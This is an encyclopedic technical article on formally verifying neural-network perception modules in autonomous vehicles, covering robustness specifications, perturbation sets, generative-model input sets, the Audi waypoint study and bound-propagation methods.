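# Formal verification of perception components in autonomous vehicles

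## The perception pipeline and what it means to verify one part of it

Formal verification of a perception component means trying to prove mathematically that one module of an autonomous vehicle's perception software behaves as specified. The perception pipeline is the chain of software modules that turns raw sensor data into a description of the vehicle's surroundings, such as which road users are nearby, where they are heading, and which space is free. Neural networks do much of this processing. A neural network is a function with thousands to billions of numerical parameters, which engineers fit to example data instead of writing rules by hand. Engineers usually check a network by running it on more examples, but a proof would also cover inputs nobody has recorded. Researchers have such proofs for small networks and narrow sets of inputs, and much of the evidence comes from aviation, simulators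 or simplified models.

Component-level verification means proving a property of one module from its inputs and outputs, without modelling the rest of the vehicle. It requires a modular design. Some vehicles instead use an end-to-end design, in which a single network maps camera pixels directly to a driving command, so there is no separate detector to verify.

### One camera frame and one lidar sweep

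Autoware, an open-source driving system, is a convenient example because it publishes the interfaces between its modules. The inputs to perception are large. *nuScenes* (Caesar, Bankiti and colleagues, 2019) describes a public driving dataset recorded by two cars, each with six cameras and a lidar, a spinning sensor that measures distances with laser pulses. Each camera took 12 images a second at 1600 by 900 pixels, so one image holds 4.32 million colour values. The lidar made 20 sweeps a second and returned up to 1.4 million points a second, or up to 70,000 per sweep. Newer sensors produce far more data. The dataset in *The Road Ahead in Autonomous Driving* (2026) has 72.5 million pixels per combined camera frame and, on average, over 900,000 lidar points.

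In Autoware's *Perception component reference implementation design*, the point cloud from the sweep goes to two places. Obstacle segmentation removes the ground points and returns the rest, including those from construction cones. A lidar detector returns a list of three-dimensional boxes, each with a position, a size, a class such as car or pedestrian, and a confidence score. The default detector, a network called CenterPoint, covers a square that extends 76.8 metres from the vehicle in each direction, and it drops objects that score below 0.35.

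The camera frame can go to a two-dimensional detector, which returns boxes in the image with classes but no distances. A separate branch reads traffic lights. The map gives a rough region of the image where a light should appear, a detector narrows that region, and a classifier takes the cropped image and returns the light's colour and any arrow. Classifiers, which take one image and return one label, are the simplest perception networks.

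Segmentation networks label every element of their input instead of drawing boxes. Camera networks label every pixel. Autoware's optional segmentation network labels every lidar point, which helps with vegetation and traffic cones, where box detectors do badly.

Fusion combines data from different sensors, either early or late in the pipeline. Autoware's late variant groups neighbouring lidar points into clusters and gives each cluster the class of the bounding box it falls into in the camera image. In the early variant, one network takes the images and point cloud together and outputs three-dimensional boxes. Autoware uses neither by default, and its documentation advises against camera-lidar fusion for the main detector wherever camera data often drops out.

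The tracker then receives lists of detected objects from up to 12 sources. It estimates where each object it already tracks will be at the time of the new data, matches these objects with the new detections, deletes stale tracks and starts new ones. Ten times a second, it outputs each object with an identity and a velocity. If one detector misses an object, the track continues. A prediction module then uses the lanes in the map to add likely future paths.

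The planner, the software that chooses the vehicle's path, receives a short description of the scene. According to Autoware's *Perception*, each object comes with a probability that it exists, class probabilities, a position with its uncertainty, a velocity, a shape and predicted paths. The planner also receives obstacle points, traffic-light states and a grid that gives each cell's probability of holding an obstacle and marks cells hidden from the sensors. An annotated moment in nuScenes contains 20 vehicles and 7 pedestrians on average, so perception reduces millions of input values to a list of a few dozen entries.

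### Two operations on boxes

Engineers need a number for how well a predicted box fits the true one. The usual choice is intersection over union (IoU), the area that two boxes share divided by the area they cover together:

IoU(A, B) = area(A ∩ B) / area(A ∪ B)

IoU runs from 0 for boxes that do not touch to 1 for identical boxes. If a pedestrian's box is 40 pixels wide and 100 tall, and the predicted box is the same size but shifted 10 pixels sideways, the two share 3,000 pixels and cover 5,000, so the IoU is 0.6. A shift of 20 pixels lowers it to 0.33. The same shift lowers IoU more for smaller objects. Caesar and colleagues therefore matched detections with true objects by the distance between their centres instead of by IoU, because a pedestrian's box seen from above is so small that a slight position error can leave no overlap.

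The other operation, non-maximum suppression (NMS), discards duplicate boxes, because the detector network tends to propose many for the same object. *Soft-NMS* (2017) describes the standard form, which keeps the box with the highest score, removes every other box whose IoU with it exceeds a threshold, and repeats on the remaining boxes. *FeatureNMS* (2020) gives 0.5 as a common threshold. In a small face-detection example in the textbook *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026), NMS reduces 60 raw detections to 2.

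Non-maximum suppression (NMS) makes detectors harder to verify because it sorts boxes by score and compares their overlap. When two overlapping boxes have nearly equal scores, a minute change in the image can reverse their order, so that a different box survives. A proof about the network's raw output therefore does not by itself establish anything about the list of boxes that the tracker receives.

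### Testing, and proving for every input

Testing runs a system on chosen inputs and records what happens. Testing whole vehicles takes a lot of driving. *Certified Control* (Jackson, Richmond and colleagues, 2021) cites an estimate that autonomous cars would have to drive 275 million miles to show with 95% confidence that they have a lower fatality rate than human drivers, who cause about one death per 100 million miles. Any change to the code invalidates the count. Simulation is cheaper, but *Monitoring and Diagnosability of Perception Systems* (Antonante, Spivak and Carlone, 2020) points out that building a realistic simulator is an open problem and that nobody can list every driving scenario in advance.

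Formal verification proves a property for every input in a mathematically defined set, whereas testing checks individual inputs. Ghalan, Rodgers and Asher (2026) illustrate the difference in *Testing Between the Test Cases*, though they studied end-to-end steering networks in a simulator, not a perception module. They rendered the same stretch of road in clear weather and in fog from identical camera positions, then blended each pair of images at strengths from 0 (clear) to 1 (full fog). For a network trained only on clear weather, full fog shifted the average steering by 0.69 of what the lane could tolerate, but fog at strength 0.41 shifted it by 1.01, just over the limit. A low sun shifted it by 0.37 at full strength and 1.87 at 0.60. A check at full strength alone would have passed the network in both conditions.

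The network left its lane on every simulated lap in fog and in low sun. Those laps used each condition at full strength, so they do not confirm the failures at intermediate strength, where Ghalan and colleagues have not yet run laps. A blend of two pictures also only approximates a photograph of thin fog. The example still shows why a finite list of test conditions can miss the worst one.

Nearly every result in this field has the same form:

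for every x in the set C, property P holds of F(x)

Here F is the module, C is the set of inputs that the claim covers, and P is what the output must satisfy. *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks* (Liu, Strong and colleagues, 2019) writes the claim as an implication: if x lies in a set X, then f(x) lies in a set Y. C and P make up the specification, and choosing them is most of the difficulty with perception.

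The property that researchers study most is local robustness, which requires the output to stay correct for every input within a stated distance of one given input. For a classifier, let x₀ be an image with a known label and ε the largest change allowed to any single colour value. Then

C = { x : |xᵢ − x₀ᵢ| ≤ ε for every colour value i }

P: the score of the correct label is higher than the score of every other label

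C is the perturbation set, the set of altered inputs that the proof covers. It is too large to test exhaustively. Even if each of the 4.32 million values in a nuScenes frame could only stay the same or change by one step up or down, the number of possible images would have more than two million digits.

*SoK* (Li, Xie and Li, 2020) recasts the question as finding the smallest margin anywhere in C, where the margin is the correct label's score minus a rival label's score. If the minimum is positive for every rival, the network is robust on C. Finding the exact minimum takes a lot of computation, so many verifiers compute a lower bound on it instead, usually by bound propagation, which carries limits on the network's values from layer to layer. If the lower bound is positive for every rival, the network is proven robust. A robust network can still fail this test. For example, if the true minimum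 is 0.3 but the computed lower bound is −0.1, the verifier cannot prove that the network is robust.

A verifier is sound if it never declares a false property proved. It is complete if, given enough time, it always either proves the property or finds a violation, meaning an input in C for which P fails. The verifier with the limit of −0.1 is sound but incomplete, so it should answer "unknown". A safety argument needs a sound verifier, but not necessarily a complete one. The annual competition for these tools reflects this in its scoring, which awards 10 points for each correct proof or violation and none for "unknown", and deducts 150 for a wrong answer (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*).

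Li and colleagues note that complete verification is NP-complete, so no known algorithm is fast in every case, and that incomplete methods gain speed by accepting looser bounds. Attacks bound the same quantity from the other side by searching for an input that breaks the property. Finding such an input disproves the property, but a failed search does not prove that the property holds.

The guarantees so far have been deterministic, meaning they cover every member of C. A probabilistic guarantee says, with a given confidence, that the property holds for at least a given share of inputs drawn from a stated distribution. For example, one might show with 99.9% confidence that a detector keeps its box on at least 99% of images with a certain kind of random noise. *BaB-prob* (2025) addresses a similar problem for classifiers, checking whether a correct answer keeps its margin under Gaussian noise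 with at least a stated probability. A probabilistic guarantee doesn't identify the inputs on which the property fails, and an attacker would look for those inputs.

Li and colleagues use "probabilistic" in a slightly different sense. The claim still covers every perturbation within the stated distance, but the verifier relies on random sampling and has a small chance, say 0.1%, of certifying a network that is not robust. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (2026) lists randomized smoothing, which classifies many noisy copies of an input and combines the answers, as a method that gives such certificates. The term "formal verification" can also mislead. *Hermes' Seal* (2026) uses it for a cryptographic proof that a detector reached a required score on selected images. That proof makes the test result trustworthy but does not cover other images.

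### A stable detector and a car that brakes

A component-level claim concerns one part of the vehicle's software, such as a pedestrian detector. An example is that, for every image that differs from a given photograph of a pedestrian crossing the road by at most two brightness levels per colour value, the detector returns a pedestrian box with an IoU of at least 0.5 with the true one. A system-level claim concerns the whole loop, which *Formal Verification Techniques for Vision-Based Autonomous Systems* (Mitra, Păsăreanu and colleagues, 2025) describes as a sensor, a perception network, a controller and the dynamics of the physical vehicle. An example is that, for every speed up to 50 km/h and every pedestrian who steps out at least 40 metres ahead, the car stops in time. Proving this requires a model of each part of the loop.

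Neither claim implies the other. The detector's proof concerns one photograph, and *Mini-Batch Robustness Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (2025) notes that designers typically care about all relevant inputs rather than the surroundings of a single one. A perfectly stable box may also produce a distance estimate that is five metres off. Conversely, the car may stop safely even if the detector misses an object in some frames. At 12 frames a second and 50 km/h, the car travels about 1.2 metres during one missed frame, and the tracker may fill in the missing detection. Researchers connect the two levels with perception contracts, which relate the true state of the world to the perception module's estimate of it.

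### Why engineers want module proofs, and why learned modules resist them

Although the whole vehicle is what has to be safe, one reason to verify a detector separately is commercial. Burgio, Ferrando and Villani (2024), in *Open Challenges in the Formal Verification of Autonomous Driving*, observe that a vehicle's parts often come from different and sometimes competing companies, which may not disclose how their products work internally. Burgio and colleagues propose assume-guarantee reasoning, in which each supplier states what its component needs from its surroundings and what it delivers in return, and the integrator checks that these statements are compatible.

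The other reason to verify a component separately is that components get replaced. Autoware's *Perception component design* explains how to add a third-party detector by connecting its output to a free input of the tracker, and Autoware's *Planning* describes a setting that swaps the rule-based planner for a learned one. Replacing the planner invalidates the evidence from miles driven, but not a proof about the detector. However, bound propagation needs the network's parameters, so the supplier of a closed product has to run the proof itself or give the parameters to an assessor.

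Engineers have proved ordinary software correct, but doing so takes a great deal of work. Jackson and colleagues cite seL4, the core of an operating system, whose roughly 10,000 lines of code took some 200,000 lines of handwritten proof and 25 to 30 person-years. The people who wrote that proof could follow the program's structure because programmers had written each branch for a purpose, which is not true of a neural network. A network's most common building block, the rectified linear unit (ReLU), replaces negative values with zero. Each unit therefore acts like a branch in a program, and n units allow up to 2ⁿ combinations. The smallest network that Ghalan and colleagues verified has 5,152 of these units. They trained it as a compact copy of a larger network because larger networks take more work to verify.

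Jackson and colleagues wrote in 2021 that verification technology could handle neither the scale of deep networks nor units such as the ReLU. The tools at VNN-COMP 2025 routinely handle ReLU networks, but scale remains a barrier. Mitra and colleagues consider formal verification out of reach for most realistic, state-of-the-art perception networks.

The other obstacle that Jackson and colleagues name is the lack of a specification, which faster verifiers would not remove. The seL4 team could write down what an operating system should do, but nobody can write down what a pedestrian is in terms of pixels, which is why engineers train a network to find pedestrians.

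## Stating what a perception module must do

"Detects every pedestrian" specifies a detector's output precisely, but not the inputs that the claim covers. A program can easily check whether the detector's list contains a box of the class pedestrian. But C, the set of inputs covered, would have to be the set of all images that show a pedestrian, and no formula over colour values picks those out. Pedestrians differ in clothing, posture and distance, and parked cars hide parts of them. The pixels may not even contain enough information to decide, because a life-size photograph of a person on a bus shelter can produce almost the same image as a person standing there.

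A verifier has no exact definition of "pedestrian" to compare a perception network with. *Verification of Neural Networks (Lecture Notes)* (2026) gives two examples of tasks that do have exact definitions, computing the maximum of a network's inputs and sorting them. A verifier can compare a network built for either task with the definition of "maximum" or "sorted".

Huang, Kwiatkowska and colleagues (2016), in *Safety Verification of Deep Neural Networks*, identified this gap for image classifiers and used local robustness to get around it. They write f for the function that gives each image the label a human would give it, and f̂ for a network that approximates f from a finite list of labelled examples. Full correctness would mean f̂(x) = f(x) for every image x, but the only way to evaluate f is to show the image to a person. The traditional measure was therefore a classifier's risk, its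 probability of error on images drawn from some distribution. Risk is an average, so a low value does not guarantee that any particular decision is correct.

Huang and colleagues instead pick one image x and a region η around it, and assume that a human would give every image in η the same label. The network should then do so too:

η = { z : ‖z − x‖ ≤ d }

f̂(z) = f̂(x) for every z in η

The formula no longer includes the human function f. Human judgement now defines the region, because the user chooses the distance d, how to measure it, and which manipulations should leave the label unchanged, such as scratches or a different camera angle. A verifier cannot check these choices. The property is still hard to satisfy. For a network trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs, the group's tool found altered pictures of cars that the network classified as a bird, a frog, an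 aeroplane and a horse.

*Mining Verdict Boundaries for Neural Network Verification* (2026) still describes local robustness as giving the same label to an image and a slightly perturbed copy. Researchers have mostly varied the region of perturbed images that the definition covers. For each new kind of region, someone has to vouch that its images are realistic and that the label should stay the same.

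### Bounded pixel change

The most common perturbation set lets every colour value move by at most ε. One variant frees only a chosen set K of values and fixes the rest:

C = { x : |xᵢ − x₀ᵢ| ≤ ε for i in K, and xᵢ = x₀ᵢ for all other i }

*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark that ranges from a single altered pixel to changes in all 150,528 inputs of a large image classifier. Another variant limits the total change instead of the change per value. Huang and colleagues measured the total by Euclidean distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. A Euclidean limit of 10 brightness levels allows one value to change by 10, or a hundred values to change by 1 each.

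The limits are usually small. Several image benchmarks in the 2026 competition use an ε of 1/255 or 2/255, which is one or two levels on the usual scale from 0 to 255. A proof for such a set covers sensor noise up to that size and any attacker who can alter the digital image by at most that much.

A specification that limits each pixel's change to a small value ε doesn't cover anything that moves the content of the image. Suppose a dark coat with a pixel value of 20 stands against a bright wall with a value of 220. If the camera shifts by one pixel, the values along the edge of the coat change by 200, although a person would hardly notice. Raising ε to 200 would allow the shifted image, but it would also allow almost any other picture.

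When ε is only one or two pixel intensity levels, the assumption that every image in the region has the same true label needs little justification, because a person can't see the changes. Larger values of ε make the property depend more on this assumption. If the region includes images that a person would label differently, the property requires the network to misclassify them.

### Brightness, contrast and blur

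A change in lighting alters many pixels by a large amount, but in a coordinated way. A simple model multiplies every value by a contrast factor a and adds a brightness offset b:

C = { clip(a·x₀ + b) : a₁ ≤ a ≤ a₂, b₁ ≤ b ≤ b₂ }

The clip function keeps the result between 0 and 255. If a runs from 0.8 to 1.2 and b is zero, a pixel of value 200 can change by up to 40 levels, and a pixel of value 10 by only 2. A pixel-by-pixel set with a single ε would need ε = 40 to cover this, and would then include images with heavy random noise in the dark areas, which the two-parameter set excludes.

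The formula also makes the verifier's job smaller. An engineer can put it in front of the network as an extra layer and treat a and b as the inputs:

for every (a, b) in the allowed ranges, P holds of F(clip(a·x₀ + b))

The problem now has two free inputs instead of millions. The fog blends of Ghalan and colleagues have the same structure, with one parameter. With so few parameters, testing on a fine grid is also practical, but a proof covers the values between the grid points as well.

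Blur replaces each value with a weighted average of its neighbours:

C = { x : xᵢ = Σⱼ kⱼ·x₀ᵢ₊ⱼ, for some allowed list of weights k }

The weights are non-negative and add up to 1. For motion blur over m pixels, m neighbouring pixels in a line each get the weight 1/m. If m is a whole number from 1 to 6, the set for one photograph contains six images, and running the network on all six shows whether it meets the requirement. A proof is worthwhile only if the weights vary continuously or blur is combined with other changes.

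Proofs over these sets cover uniform changes in exposure and camera shake that blurs the whole image equally. They don't cover a shadow across half of a pedestrian, glare from a wet road, or the blur from a moving car's camera, which smears nearby objects more than distant ones. Whoever vouches for the set has to know how the camera behaves, because a longer exposure also changes the noise and saturates bright areas, and many cameras store values that aren't proportional to the light they received. The verifier doesn't check whether the formula matches the camera, so the proof applies to real images only as far as the formula describes them accurately.

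### Rotation and camera movement

For a rotation of the image by an angle θ, the new value at position p is the old value at the position that the rotation carries to p:

C = { x : x(p) = x₀(R₋θ p) for every position p, with |θ| ≤ θ_max }

R₋θ is the rotation back by θ, and the software interpolates when the rotated point falls between pixels. Rotation has only one parameter, but each pixel's value can rise and fall sharply as edges pass over it, which makes tight bounds harder to compute than for brightness.

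Rotating a photograph imitates a camera that rolls around its viewing axis. A camera that moves forwards or sideways is harder to imitate, because near objects shift more than far ones and hidden surfaces come into view. A single photograph doesn't contain that information. The MetaRoom benchmark gets it from a very dense point cloud of indoor scenes, from which software can render an image for any camera position. If I(a) is the image after the camera has moved by a, the set that one would like to cover is

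{ I(a) : |a| ≤ r }

The competition uses a simpler set. For each pixel, the benchmark's designers take the lowest and highest value that occurs anywhere in the movement, and let every pixel vary independently between the two:

C = { x : min I(a)ᵢ ≤ xᵢ ≤ max I(a)ᵢ for every i }, with both limits taken over |a| ≤ r

Every rendered image lies in this set, so a proof for the set also holds for the rendered images. However, the set also includes many images that no camera position would produce, because they mix pixel values from different positions. The rendered images form a one-parameter curve, while the competition's set can vary in up to 5,376 directions, one for each colour value of a 32 by 56 image. As r grows, edges pass over more pixels, and each of those pixels gets a wide range.

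That may be one reason why the radii are so small. Ladner and colleagues give examples of 10⁻⁵ metres for a movement along one axis and 2.5 × 10⁻⁴ degrees for a rotation around another. A car at 50 km/h travels 10⁻⁵ metres in less than a microsecond, and the rotation shifts the camera's aim by less than half a millimetre at a distance of 100 metres. The vibration of a car body is far larger than either, so a proof at these radii shows how to state the property but doesn't establish a tolerance that is useful for a vehicle.

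The networks are also small, with four or six convolutional layers, and sort indoor objects into 20 classes for robots. The people who scanned the rooms and wrote the renderer vouch for the images. In their model the scene is static, so a proof covers camera motion but not moving objects.

### Images from a generative model

Rain, dirt on the lens and the many ways a car can look have no short formula. Researchers therefore train a generative model, a network G that turns a short list of numbers z into an image. The numbers are called latent variables. The perturbation set is everything that G produces from a region Z:

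C = { G(z) : z in Z }

As with brightness, the verifier treats G and the perception network F as one network and checks F(G(z)) for every z in Z.

The distribution-shift benchmark applies this to handwritten digits. Its generative model takes an unperturbed digit x₀ and a latent description of a distortion, and produces the distorted digit. The distortion is shear, which slants the digit. A further network computes the average distortion μ(x₀) for this digit, and the set contains everything within a fixed distance of it:

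C = { G(x₀, z) : ‖z − μ(x₀)‖ ≤ r }

A proof shows that the classifier labels every image in this set correctly. The proof covers one digit and one kind of distortion, as the model has learned to generate it. Shear is a convenient test case because it has an exact formula, but the method is more interesting for conditions that don't have one.

The cGAN benchmark is closer to driving. A conditional generative adversarial network (cGAN) consists of two networks that engineers train against each other. The generator draws images that match a given condition, and the discriminator learns to tell them from real ones. In this benchmark the condition is the distance d to a vehicle ahead, and four more numbers z control the rest of the scene. The discriminator also estimates the distance from the image. The property is that the estimate stays close to the requested distance:

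for every d with |d − d₀| ≤ δ and every z in Z, the estimate from G(d, z) lies within δ′ of d₀

where δ′ is slightly larger than δ. The images measure 32 by 32 or 64 by 64 pixels, and the combined networks have between 500,000 and 68 million parameters but only five inputs.

This property refers to the true distance, which isn't possible when the input set is built around a photograph. Mitra and colleagues note that it is unrealistic to define lane markings by the colours of pixels, but easy to require that a lane detector estimate the car's distance from the lane's centre to within a given error. A network verifier can't normally check such a requirement, because the true distance isn't one of the network's inputs. A generator that takes the distance as an input solves this problem. Another benchmark in the competition uses the same approach for an aircraft on a taxiway. Its inputs are the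 aircraft's offset from the centre line, its heading error and two latent variables between −0.8 and 0.8. The property limits the controller's output to a band around a linear function of the offset and heading error.

The drawback is that the "true distance" of a generated image is defined as the distance given to the generator, even if the image shows the car somewhere else. If the generator is given 10 metres but produces an image of a car at 12, a proof for 10 metres actually applies to 12. In the cGAN benchmark, the network that estimates the distance is also the discriminator that was trained alongside the generator, so both could have the same error. A carmaker would want the proof to cover its own distance estimator and use a separately validated generator.

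Parameshwaran and Wang (2025), in *Scalable and Interpretable Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers for Autonomous Vehicles*, used a generative model to express "images in which the road turns right". They studied two end-to-end steering networks in the CARLA driving simulator, not a separate perception module. They trained a variational autoencoder, which compresses each image to a few latent variables and then reconstructs it. Here it compressed 80 by 64 greyscale images to eight variables. They then grouped the images by steering value, took latent samples z₁ to zₙ for one group, and used the smallest convex region around them:

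C = { D(z) : z in conv(z₁, …, zₙ) }

D is the half of the autoencoder that reconstructs images. Two of the five properties required the steering value to have the correct sign, and three required it to stay in a given range, such as 0.1 to 0.4. Both networks satisfied all five on clean images. The autoencoder was then retrained with images at altered brightness. The smaller network failed one range property when brightness varied from 80% to 120% of the original. The larger network satisfied all five properties for variations up to 60% to 140%, but failed one sign property and one range property at 50% to 150%. The same procedure was repeated for vertical motion blur, with blur lengths from 1 to 6 pixels.

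Most of these proofs took less than a second. Verifying two sign properties directly on the pixels took three to five seconds, but the pixel sets contain different images, so the two methods didn't prove the same thing.

The method also has a weakness in how it forms the groups. Parameshwaran and Wang describe the labels as steering values recorded from the simulator's autopilot. However, the formula that defines the groups uses the output of the network under test, so an image belongs to the "right" group if the network steers right on it. If the network steers the wrong way on a bend, the image goes into the wrong group and the method doesn't count the error. The proof then mainly shows that the network behaves consistently between the sampled images.

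When a generative model defines the images a proof covers, confidence that they are the right images depends on the training data and the quality of the training rather than on a person's judgment. The model may omit images that occur on the road, so that the proof covers less than it appears to, or generate images that never occur, which can make the proof fail even if the module handles every real image correctly. Parameshwaran and Wang explicitly assume that replacing an image with its reconstruction changes the steering output by at most a small amount, and they aim for about 1%. Engineers can measure this change on recorded images, but nobody has proved the limit holds for images the car has yet to see.

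### The Audi waypoint network

*Towards Safety Verification of Direct Perception Neural Networks* (DATE conference, 2020), a study by Cheng, Huang and colleagues with Audi, avoided generating images. It examined a network that Audi had developed as a standby for a conventional perception system. The network reads a camera image and outputs the next waypoint and the orientation the vehicle should follow. This is called direct perception because the network skips the list of objects and lane markings.

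They wanted the network never to direct the car strongly to the left when the road in the image bends strongly to the right. The output half of this property is a set of linear inequalities on the waypoint. They considered the input half practically impossible to write as constraints on pixels, so they trained a second, small network, called an input property characterizer, to recognise it. People label images according to whether the road bends right, and the characterizer learns to reproduce those labels. It takes as input the values computed at a layer l near the output of Audi's network, rather than the image itself. At that layer, a few neurons represent high-level features of the scene.

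Both the characterizer and the last layers of Audi's network depend on the image only through the values at layer l. The verifier can therefore ignore everything before that layer. Let v be a list of values at layer l, h the characterizer, and g the remaining layers of Audi's network. The claim to prove is

for every v in S: if h(v) = 1, then g(v) is not "strongly left"

The proof is small even if the full network has millions of neurons. The important choice is S, the set of values that layer l can take.

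If S contains every possible list of numbers, any proof is sound, but the attempt will usually fail because it has to cover values that no image produces. Bound propagation gives a tighter S by computing limits on layer l's values over all possible images. Cheng and colleagues found this unhelpful as well, because "all possible images" includes pictures without any texture, and the verifier kept returning counterexamples that experts rejected as nothing a camera would see.

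They therefore built S from data. They ran the training images through the network and recorded the smallest and largest values of each neuron at layer l. If a neuron's values ran from −0.1 to 0.6, the proof assumes it always stays in that interval. Intervals alone were often too loose, so in some cases they also recorded the smallest and largest differences between the values of neighbouring neurons. The images came from one segment of the A9 motorway in Germany, in varying weather and lanes.

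A new image may produce values at layer l outside these limits, so Cheng and colleagues add a run-time monitor that raises a warning when this happens. This is an assume-guarantee argument, in which the proof assumes that v lies in S and the monitor checks that assumption while the car drives. Under these conditions, they proved that the network can't direct the car to the far left when the road bends right, but they couldn't prove that it never directs the car straight ahead on such a bend.

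They suspect that the network itself caused that failure, but other causes are possible. S may contain combinations of neuron values that no image produces, or the characterizer may report a bend on some straight roads, where driving straight ahead is correct.

Getting from the proved claim to the wanted one requires two assumptions. One is that v lies in S. The monitor handles this well, because while it runs it detects whether the proof applies to each frame. Without the monitor, the proof still holds for values in S, but nobody knows which frames those are. If a car leaves the motorway for a mountain road at night, v could be outside S for the whole trip with no sign of it. Even with the monitor, the vehicle needs a safe way to respond to a warning. If the warning comes while the standby is driving, the vehicle needs some other way to continue or stop.

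The other assumption, which no monitor checks, is that the characterizer is right. Cheng and colleagues first assume that a characterizer without errors on its training data will make none on any image. Without this assumption, they claim the property only with probability 1 − γ, where γ is the probability that an image shows a right bend and the characterizer misses it, because the proof does not cover such images. This weaker claim also requires the network to behave safely on every training image that the characterizer misses.

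This figure can overstate how much the proof covers, because γ measures missed bends as a share of all images. Suppose that 1% of images show a strong right bend and the characterizer misses half of them. Then γ is 0.5% and the guarantee is 99.5%, although the proof covers only half of the bends. It would be better to report the share of bends that the characterizer misses. Engineers would have to estimate that share from new images, since a characterizer with a perfect training score makes no errors on its training data.

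The opposite mistake, reporting a bend where there is none, does not affect soundness. It only adds cases for the verifier to check, which can cause a proof to fail.

The method also works only for properties that can be recovered from the layer to which the characterizer is attached. Cheng and colleagues tried to train a characterizer for traffic in the neighbouring lanes, but it did little better than chance. They attribute this to the network discarding information that it doesn't need for its output. The waypoint may hardly depend on cars in other lanes, so the last layers contain little information about them. Attaching the characterizer to an earlier layer might recover the information, but it would make the proof larger.

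### Properties that need no true label

Some requirements compare the module's outputs with each other instead of with the truth. *Verification of Neural Networks (Lecture Notes)* gives a general form that compares two inputs:

for all x and x′ in R: if xᵢ = x′ᵢ for every i in K, then F gives x and x′ the same class

If K contains the pixels of a traffic sign and R allows a range of backgrounds, this means the background must not change the class, and nobody has to supply that class. Another example from the same notes is permutation invariance, which means the output doesn't depend on the order of the inputs. This makes sense for a lidar network because a point cloud represents the same scene whatever the order of its points.

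*Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) explains that VNN-LIB, the common file format for specifications, needed special tooling to express properties that compare several runs of a network. Version 2.0 of the format, which the 2026 competition introduced, allows several networks in one property. The competition included 50 monotonicity problems in the new format, but they concern networks that issue turn advisories to aircraft from five numbers rather than from images.

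For a vehicle, the natural truth-free property is consistency over time. If a detector finds a pedestrian in the middle of the image, the pedestrian shouldn't vanish in the next frame. Temporal logic, a notation for statements about sequences, can express this:

□ ( detected(o) ∧ central(o) → ◯ detected(o) )

The symbol □ means "at every time step" and ◯ means "at the next time step". The formula requires that whenever the detector reports object o in the central part of the image, it also reports o one frame later. Spatial logics add relations between regions, such as one box overlapping another or being to its left. Researchers have developed combined notations for perception, including Timed Quality Temporal Logic and Spatio-Temporal Perception Logic, and used them to evaluate detector output on recorded driving data.

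That use is monitoring, in which a program reads the list of detections for each frame and reports where the formula fails. This establishes the property only for those recordings. A proof would need a set that contains every realistic pair of consecutive images, accounting for how other road users can move between them. A single property would have to cover the detector's outputs for both images, with a rule for deciding whether two boxes belong to the same object. None of the benchmarks that Ladner and colleagues describe has this form. Parameshwaran and Wang write their steering properties in temporal logic with the □ symbol, but they verify a limit on the output for each single image, without relating one frame to the next.

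A useless detector can also be consistent. A detector that never reports anything satisfies the formula above because the formula's condition never applies. A detector that reports the same non-existent pedestrian in every frame also satisfies it.

### A stable wrong answer

Local robustness as Huang and colleagues define it has the same weakness. If the network mistakes a stop sign for a speed limit sign in every image in the region, the decision counts as safe, so a proof of local robustness can certify a misclassification.

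Researchers usually address this by requiring the correct label instead of an unchanged one, as the classifier formula in the previous section does for an image whose label is known. If the network misclassifies that image, the property fails. Researchers then report certified accuracy, the share of test images that the network classifies correctly and for which a verifier has also proved robustness, so stable errors don't count. Ladner and colleagues list a CIFAR-10 classifier that labels 83.54% of its test images correctly and has a certified accuracy of 66.04% for changes of up to two brightness levels.

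This fixes the definition for labelled images, but not for the frames a car's camera records as it drives, because no one has labelled them. High certified accuracy makes it likely that the network will handle a new frame well if the frame resembles the test images, but this is the kind of statistical argument that Huang and colleagues wanted to improve on.

A better defence of the unlabelled property is that its failures are informative, even though its successes may not be. If all images in a region have the same true label and the network gives two of them different labels, at least one answer is wrong, even if nobody knows which. Engineers can use such pairs to retrain the network. They can also run the check during operation. Mitra and colleagues describe work on aircraft taxiing that uses local analyses of the network as run-time guards, to filter out inputs on which it behaves incorrectly.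 Such a guard catches decisions close to a boundary between labels, but it misses a stop sign that the network misclassifies by a wide margin. Detecting that error requires information that the formula leaves out, such as a human label, a map or a second sensor.

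## How a network is proved robust, and results for traffic-sign classifiers

Once an engineer has fixed the input set and the required output, a verifier has to show that no input in the set breaks the requirement. Most verifiers do this by computing limits on the network's output. They differ in how tight those limits are, and in what they do when the limits are too loose. A network with one input and two ReLUs is enough to show the main methods:

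y = ReLU(x + 1) − ReLU(x), with x between −0.5 and 0.5

When x is negative, the second term is zero and y = x + 1, which runs from 0.5 to 1. When x is positive, the terms are x + 1 and x, so y is exactly 1. The true range of y is therefore 0.5 to 1. Suppose we want to prove that y is at least 0.25. This is true by a margin of 0.25, but the simplest method fails to prove it.

### Intervals and straight lines

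That method is interval arithmetic, which computes a range for each value separately. Here x + 1 lies between 0.5 and 1.5, and so does ReLU(x + 1). ReLU(x) lies between 0 and 0.5. Subtracting these ranges gives y a lower limit of 0.5 − 0.5 = 0 and an upper limit of 1.5 − 0 = 1.5. These limits are correct, but a lower limit of 0 doesn't prove that y is at least 0.25. The lower limit combines the smallest value of ReLU(x + 1), which occurs at x = −0.5, with the largest value of ReLU(x), which occurs at x = 0.5, although no single x produces both.

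Linear bounds avoid this by keeping x in the formula. The first term causes no trouble, because x + 1 is always positive and ReLU(x + 1) is simply x + 1. ReLU(x) has a kink at zero, but it never rises above the straight line that joins its two end points:

ReLU(x) ≤ 0.5x + 0.25

Putting this line in place of ReLU(x) gives a lower bound on y:

y ≥ (x + 1) − (0.5x + 0.25) = 0.5x + 0.75

The right-hand side is smallest at x = −0.5, where it equals 0.5. This proves the property, and the bound is exact here.

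An upper limit on y needs a line that stays below ReLU(x). Any line ax with a slope a between 0 and 1 does so:

y ≤ (x + 1) − ax = (1 − a)x + 1

The upper limit is 1.5 with a = 0, no better than with intervals, and 1 with a = 1, which is exact. Both limits are sound, so a poor slope can prevent the verifier from proving a true property but can't lead it to prove a false one. In a large network, the best slope for one ReLU depends on the slopes chosen for the others. A verifier can adjust all the slopes together in small steps, each in the direction that tightens the final bound. Researchers call this an optimised relaxation, where a relaxation is any simpler, looser substitute for the exact function. The search can stop at any point because every intermediate choice of slopes gives a sound bound.

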